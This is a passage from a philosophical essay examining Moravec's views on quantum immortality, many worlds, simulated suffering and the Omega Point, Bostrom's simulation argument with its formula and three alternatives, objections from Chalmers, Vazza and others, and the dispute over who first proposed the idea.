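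Mallah also argues from our age. If we had an infinite afterlife, almost all of our experience would be in it, and we would be very unlikely to find ourselves at an ordinary human age. The argument does not rule out an afterlife whose weight shrinks fast enough for the total to stay finite, as it might under Moravec's rule. Mallah accepts that possibility but denies that it is immortality in any meaningful sense.

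Believers in many worlds still disagree, and *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* divides them into "immortalists" and "mortalists". Mallah admits that preferences cannot be incorrect, so someone who truly cares only that some copy survives has made no error. But he thinks almost nobody has that preference, and he warns that some believers have considered acting on the idea. Moravec's argument gives nobody a reason to expect to survive death.

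Müller imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan her brain and simulate her after her death. She asks whether she will really wake up in the simulation, and his answer is to "be hopeful". In his view, the simulated world exists mathematically whether or not the company runs it, though she would be unlikely to wake up in a complicated paradise tailored to her wishes. However, his theory assumes that every self state has a successor, so it isn't evidence that anyone survives.

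### Travel by tuning knob

Moravec thinks our superintelligent successors could use the same principle to travel. An individual might build a body with a knob that adapts it to a slightly higher speed of light. After turning the knob, the traveller could exist only in a universe with that higher speed, and so should find itself in one. It would see old acquaintances die amid fireworks as formerly stable atoms fell apart. Turning the knob back would not revive them.

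Moravec then says the method is probably too crude, because mechanical faults are far more likely to keep frustrating the attempt than the speed of light is to change. This follows from the simplicity rule. If, for example, a jammed knob takes 20 bits of coincidence to explain and a change in physics takes 200, the traveller is 2^180 times as likely to meet a jammed knob. Moravec still hopes that successors with fine control over large regions of the universe could steer among worlds by making delicate adjustments, but he does not say what they would adjust.

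The plan depends on ignoring every world in which the traveller dies, and a better mechanism would not change that. The world with the old speed of light still exists and contains the traveller's body, which no longer works. Anyone who rejects the inference about death should regard turning the knob as suicide.

### Cruelty in a sealed simulation

If every possible world is real, then all possible suffering exists whatever we do. Moravec concludes that someone who simulates people in agony does not create their suffering. It "preexists", and the programmer only observes it, like the author of a sad novel. Moravec says the same of "secure physical enclosures", so his argument also applies to flesh-and-blood prisoners in a sealed room.

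Heinrich reaches a similar conclusion with the story of Eric, a graduate student who programs a giant hand to crush the inhabitants of a simulated world. In Heinrich's view, Eric only changes which of infinitely many universes he is watching.

The obvious objection is that torture is wrong because of what it does to the victim, and this view removes that reason. Moravec acknowledges that the implications are "scary", but replies that our choices select the world we must then live in. Cruelty to a character in a game is mostly undone once the player forgets it, but physical actions have consequences that spread and cannot be reversed. Simulated cruelty might also warp the people who watch it, and tortured minds might escape into data networks or physical bodies and take revenge.

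These are reasons for a torturer to be careful. They treat the victim only as a possible source of trouble, so Moravec has no objection left in the case at issue, where nobody can escape and the torturer will forget everything. A person can also believe that all possible worlds are real without accepting his conclusion, as Lewis did. In Larry Niven's story *All the Myriad Ways* (1968), people commit suicide because every choice gets made in some world anyway. The University of Manchester page reports that Lewis rejected the characters' argument for indifference.

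Müller makes a parallel claim about ending a simulation. Suppose a computer runs a world with no outside interference, and one of its inhabitants is Charlie. If the owner switches the computer off, Charlie disappears from the screen. But Charlie's future depends only on her self state, and induction from that state still points to the same world, so she carries on essentially unaffected. Müller compares such a simulation to a movie rather than a zoo. The shutdown does remove a very small contribution to her chances, which came from the possibility that her world is running inside ours.

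If the owner interferes with the simulation by putting a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house, Müller expects Charlie to go on living in a world without the rabbit. The person on the screen, who sees the rabbit, is now someone else with Charlie's memories. Müller sees no reason to think that this person is any less conscious than Charlie was. If the owner had sent a torturer instead, the victim would still be conscious.

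Müller also keeps the ordinary reason to treat the people around us well. When someone's self state contains enough information about our shared world, our actions change what that person should expect to experience. His example is hugging a friend, who will then be happy. The same reasoning applies to a prisoner in a sealed room. Moravec could have said something similar, since his simplicity rule makes some futures more likely than others for each of us, and a torturer makes a painful future much more likely for the prisoner.

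Neither author provides that kind of reason in the case of a closed simulation. But someone who is unsure whether the simulated people would exist anyway still has a good reason not to run a simulation full of suffering. Running it could create victims who would not otherwise have existed, and almost nothing is lost by leaving it off, even if they would exist anyway.

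## Will superintelligent minds re-create us, and are we already simulated?

Moravec did once argue that we are almost certainly simulated, but he did so in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, six years before the essay. He expects machines to spread through space and compete by making better and better use of matter, until every bit of activity in the inhabited universe is part of a useful computation. He then estimates how many people such a universe could hold:

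- A human brain takes less than 10^15 bits to encode. A body and its surroundings might take a thousand times more, so one person with an immediate environment needs about 10^18 bits.
- A city of a million people needs 10^24 bits.
- The solar system has about 10^56 atoms. At 100 atoms per bit it can store 10^54 bits, which is room for 10^30 cities.
- With 10^11 stars in a galaxy and 10^11 galaxies in the visible universe, the total is 10^52 cities.

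Moravec gives the last figure as 10^51, a slip that doesn't affect the argument. He regards 100 atoms per bit as a conservative estimate, because a calculation by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein suggests that something with the mass and volume of a hydrogen atom could store about a megabyte.

Moravec doesn't expect many of the inhabitants of a future cyberspace to be human. A human mind with a simulated body would be as clumsy among the native AIs as a diver in a diving suit among dolphins, and competition would push it to give up that body. But the superminds might occasionally think about us, as we sometimes look at a single bacterium under a microscope. A powerful enough mind could recall a person in such detail that the person would be alive inside the thought. Moravec concludes that even if these minds spend only a minute fraction of their energy on the human past, they will replay our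 whole history many times, with variations. He says the present moment "almost certainly is" part of such a replay.

Superintelligent minds would have ample capacity to re-create us. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and the cities of a single solar system could hold all of them 10^25 times over. A billionth of a billionth of that capacity would still hold everyone 10 million times over. But having the capacity doesn't mean they would choose to use it that way.

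In *Superhumanism*, an interview for Wired (Platt, 1995), Moravec bases the argument on the number of copies. He says that robots will re-create us "any number of times", while the original world exists at most once. If there were a million copies and one original, the chance of being in the original would be about one in a million. Moravec adds that we might as well pretend that this world is real. According to the predictions database at Elon University, the interview describes the machines reconstructing our civilisation by tracing atomic events backward in time, and Moravec says that preserving us this way will take very little of their resources.

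### The Omega Point

The 1998 essay omits the count but keeps the idea that later minds will re-create us. Moravec mentions successors who might reconstitute us after death, and reports a much grander version of the idea from the cosmologists Barrow and Tipler.

Barrow and Tipler predicted that the universe is massive enough to stop expanding and collapse. By then, intelligence descended from ours would fill it as a single mind, perhaps encoded in the background radiation from the big bang. As space shrinks, the radiation gets hotter and its frequencies rise, so the mind thinks faster and has more ways to store information. The mind must keep its parts in contact, and it can draw energy from the uneven collapse. Barrow and Tipler calculated that each time the remaining time halved, the mind could do more computing than it had during the previous halving.

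Suppose a year is left, and the mind takes a trillion steps in the first six months, at least as many in the next three months, at least as many in the six weeks after that, and so on. It would take infinitely many steps before the year ended. To the mind, this would be an eternity, with time to re-create every moment of the past. Tipler called the end state the *Omega Point*.

Barrow and Tipler also suggest that this last act of interpretation is what makes our universe real. This conflicts with Moravec's argument in the rest of the essay that people in a simulated world exist even if no one outside interprets the simulation. If he is right, we exist whether or not a cosmic mind ever remembers us.

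Evidence from physics also counts against the proposal. In 1998, the year of the essay, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The Omega Point could happen only if this acceleration ended and the expansion reversed. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) reports that the physicist Freeman Dyson had found that life in an ever-expanding universe could process unlimited information with finite energy, but that after the discovery Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that the recoverable information is finite, barring exotic gravitational effects.

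The fate of the universe matters to anyone who hopes to be resurrected. To re-create a particular dead person, our successors would need information about that person, and much of it has left the Earth as light and heat that nothing can overtake. These traces of the past would converge on the final mind if the universe collapsed, but would keep receding if it expanded forever.

Successors without records could try every possible brain instead. But if describing a brain takes 10^15 bits, the number of possible brains has about 300 trillion digits, while Moravec's 10^52 cities have room for only 10^58 people. Only an endless computation could try every brain. So even superintelligent successors could probably not bring back most of the dead, although they could make any number of people similar to them.

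The counting argument still holds, because it requires only a large number of simulated people with experiences like ours, whether or not they match anyone who really lived. In 1992 Moravec thought our own moment was most likely "a complete fabrication".

### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, begins by assuming that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the computational processes of a human brain in enough detail, such as down to individual synapses. This is a modest form of substrate-independence, and it doesn't support the idea that clocks or rocks are conscious.

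He then estimates the cost of an *ancestor-simulation*, his term for a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind:

100 billion people × 50 years each × 30 million seconds per year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second.

Bostrom estimates that simulating all of human history would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, though multiplying his figures gives about ten times that. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so even with the correction it could run the simulation in about 15 millionths of a second. Bostrom's lower estimate of the brain's computing power comes from Moravec's work on the retina.

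Bostrom's simulation needs less computing power because it leaves out most of the world. Simulators can skip the inside of the Earth, compress distant stars, and fill in microscopic detail when someone looks. If anyone notices a mistake, the simulators can edit that person's brain or rerun the simulation from a few seconds earlier. He makes an exception for our computers, allowing for continuous simulation down to their logic elements, because we can check their results.

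The core of the argument is a fraction. Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to a "posthuman" stage, with technology close to the physical limits. Let f_I be the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I the average number that each interested civilisation runs. For every original history there are then f_P × f_I × N_I simulated ones. If each history contains the same number of people on average, the fraction of people who are simulated is

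f_sim = f_P f_I N_I ÷ (f_P f_I N_I + 1).

If only one civilisation in a hundred survives (f_P = 0.01), only one in a hundred survivors is interested in running simulations (f_I = 0.01), and each interested one runs a million (N_I = 1,000,000), then f_P f_I N_I = 100 and f_sim = 100/101, or about 0.99. The fraction would fall to a half if survival and interest were each ten times rarer.

Bostrom applies this fraction to our own case using what he calls a bland indifference principle. If we knew that x% of all people with human-type experiences were simulated, and had no evidence about which group we belonged to, we should believe with x% probability that we are simulated. He compares this to a harmless genetic sequence that x% of people carry. Until you have your DNA tested, you should give yourself an x% chance of carrying it.

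Since N_I could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Bostrom recommends dividing our belief roughly evenly among the three propositions. More than twenty years later, in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number. In 1992 Moravec went straight to the third proposition because he assumed that our successors would survive and would sometimes think about us.

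### Counting people when every world exists

| | Moravec in 1992 and 1995 | Bostrom in 2003 | Moravec in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | We are almost certainly simulated | At least one of three propositions is true | Every possible world is real to its inhabitants |
| What must physically exist | Computers that replay human history | Such computers, but only if the third proposition is true | Nothing |
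| How observers count | Each copy counts as much as the original | People with human-type experiences count equally | Observers in simpler worlds count for more |

The third column undermines the other two. If all possible worlds are real, there are infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people, so the fraction who are simulated has no fixed value. If we list the two kinds alternately, half the people on the list are simulated. But we could also list a thousand unsimulated people for each simulated one without running out of either kind, and then only about one in a thousand would be simulated.

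For a single infinite universe, Bostrom proposes using densities. We draw a sphere around the computer that runs our simulation, on the lowest level of reality. We work out what fraction of the observations inside the sphere are of a given type, and see what that fraction approaches as the sphere grows. This method can't be extended to Moravec's possible worlds, because distance between worlds isn't defined.

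Moravec's preference for simple worlds could supply the missing weights. In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2017, first drafted in 2014), Leuenberger applies a rule of this kind to Bostrom's argument. He describes a mind by the laws of its universe and a program that locates the mind within it. Simulated and biological people in the same universe share those laws, but a program that locates a mind in a processor may be longer or shorter than one that locates it in a brain. Each extra bit halves the weight, so Leuenberger multiplies the number of people of each kind by their average weight before comparing them.

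The example above had 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one, which gives a 99% chance that we are simulated. If simulated minds take seven more bits to pick out than unsimulated ones, their weight falls by a factor of 128 and the chance drops to 44%. If they take seven fewer bits, the chance rises to 99.99%.

Leuenberger concludes that Bostrom's three propositions are a "false trilemma", because all three could be false of us if simulated minds have low enough weight. But he doesn't estimate the length of any of these programs, so we don't know the direction of the correction. A difference of seven bits is also tiny, and choosing another programming language could reverse it.

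We can describe our world directly by giving its laws and our place in it, whereas describing it as a simulation requires the laws of an outer universe, directions to the computer, and a way to read the computer's states. The simulation description will usually be longer, unless the outer universe is simpler than ours and produces simulations like ours in abundance. The rule Moravec adopted in 1998 therefore tends to count against what he had said in 1992 and 1995, a conflict he doesn't discuss.

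### More ways for the argument to fail

Chalmers is sympathetic to Bostrom's argument but thinks its three alternatives are too few. His *Online Appendices for Reality+* lists further "sim blockers", or reasons why most people like us might not be simulated. Conscious or intelligent simulations may be impossible, or they may take too much computing power. Simulators may deliberately avoid making them conscious. Posthumans might also create more unsimulated people than simulated ones, for instance by re-enacting human history with living people on other planets. Bostrom excludes some of these by assumption, but Chalmers finds it arbitrary to treat a doubtful assumption about consciousness differently from a doubtful claim about survival.

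The assumption about consciousness needs an argument. In *Simulation Scenarios*, a reply to Chalmers, Godfrey-Smith (2025) argues that some of the main reasons people give for it are bad. One common reason is that a perfect simulation of someone's brain and body would behave exactly like that person, but this doesn't show that the simulation would feel anything.

Chalmers also finds a gap in the logic. Bostrom shows that either a blocker exists or most people like us are simulated. It follows that we should be confident in the whole statement "either a blocker exists or we are simulated." It does not follow that either a blocker exists or we should be confident that we are simulated, because there might be no blocker without our knowing it. Correcting this changes Bostrom's argument only slightly.

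The indifference principle is more controversial. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga, Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth when its defenders create ten duplicates of him, each with exactly his experiences. They tell him they will torture any duplicate who presses the button. He is ten times as likely to be a duplicate as the original, according to the principle, so he should not press it. Many philosophers think the original still has reason to believe he is the original. Chalmers replies to a related objection with the example of a zoo visitor who knows that nine out of ten zebras are holograms. Even a visitor looking at a real zebra would be foolish to be sure it was real. I see no reason to treat Dr Evil differently, since he can't tell from anything he sees which one he is.

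The astrophysicist Franco Vazza objects that a simulation would take too much energy. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), he uses a principle from black-hole physics that limits how much information a region can contain, and calculates the minimum energy needed to encode that information. Encoding the visible universe in full detail would take about 10^30 times all the energy the universe contains. Encoding the Earth alone would take roughly the energy equivalent of the mass of a globular cluster, a ball of hundreds of thousands of stars, and the simulators would need that much again at every time step.

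Vazza's third case is a coarser Earth, with only enough detail to match our observations of the most energetic neutrinos that pass through the planet. This takes about 1.65 × 10^51 bits, and Moravec's rearranged solar system could hold 600 times that much. Encoding it would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. The obstacle here is speed, because Vazza calculates that even a black hole used as a computer would need a geologically long time to simulate one second.

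Bostrom replies that critiques of this kind "miss the point", since he never supposed that anyone would simulate the whole planet. The simulators, he says, need only produce what the observers notice. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* (Edge and Brown, 2026), a commentary on Vazza's *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, also defends Bostrom's version. Vazza considers simulating only brains, and concedes that physics can hardly rule this out for a single brain. But he thinks that simulating many people who share a world would quickly come to require as many resources as simulating a detailed Earth. Edge and Brown object that he asserts this without showing it.

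They are right, because a neutrino detector records flashes of light, and a simulator could invent the flashes without tracking the neutrino through the Earth. Vazza acknowledges in a footnote that the simulators could keep astronomers busy with fake data using modest resources. His figures rule out a complete copy of our universe run from inside a universe like ours, but neither Moravec's argument nor Bostrom's requires one.

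*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) objects on logical grounds that our universe cannot be simulated, because a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can establish. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that this limits what we can prove about the universe, and that nobody has shown that nature must solve an unsolvable problem to get from one moment to the next. The reply is convincing, because a computer can run a program one step at a time even if no general method can predict whether the program will ever stop.

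### Who had the idea first?

In 2007 Charles Platt complained that in the 1990s Moravec had "propounded exactly the same concept" as Bostrom. Boing Boing's *Hans Moravec on living inside a simulation* prints his complaint with the passage from the Wired interview. Platt is right about the counting argument, since Moravec had already said in print that copies would outnumber the original and that we are therefore probably copies. But Bostrom added a formula, a principle for applying the count to ourselves, and alternatives to Moravec's conclusion. He also does not conclude that we are simulated.

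Bostrom does not mention Moravec when he describes the idea's origin in the FAQ. He writes that he had studied the long-term future of technology and observation selection effects, the theory of how to reason from the fact that one exists as a particular observer. For a couple of years he tried a rough version of the idea on colleagues during coffee breaks. Then one evening, while he was a lecturer at Yale, he realized on the way to the gym that he could make it rigorous.

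He knew Moravec's work. He had invited Moravec's 1998 paper on computer hardware, and his 2003 paper cites *Mind Children* for the retina estimate and *Robot* on how soon machines might match human minds, but neither for the idea that we are simulated. Transhumanists were also discussing that idea. In September 1996, *Moravec interview in Rage* (More 1996) announced an interview in which Moravec discussed how to tell whether we are living in a virtual reality.

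A commenter in the forum thread *How did Nick Bostrom come up with the “Simulation argument”?* suggests that Bostrom read the idea, forgot it, and later mistook it for his own. That is possible, but the commenter has no evidence, and another participant thinks Bostrom may never have seen the Wired interview. Neither Moravec's nor Bostrom's published account shows that Bostrom borrowed the argument.
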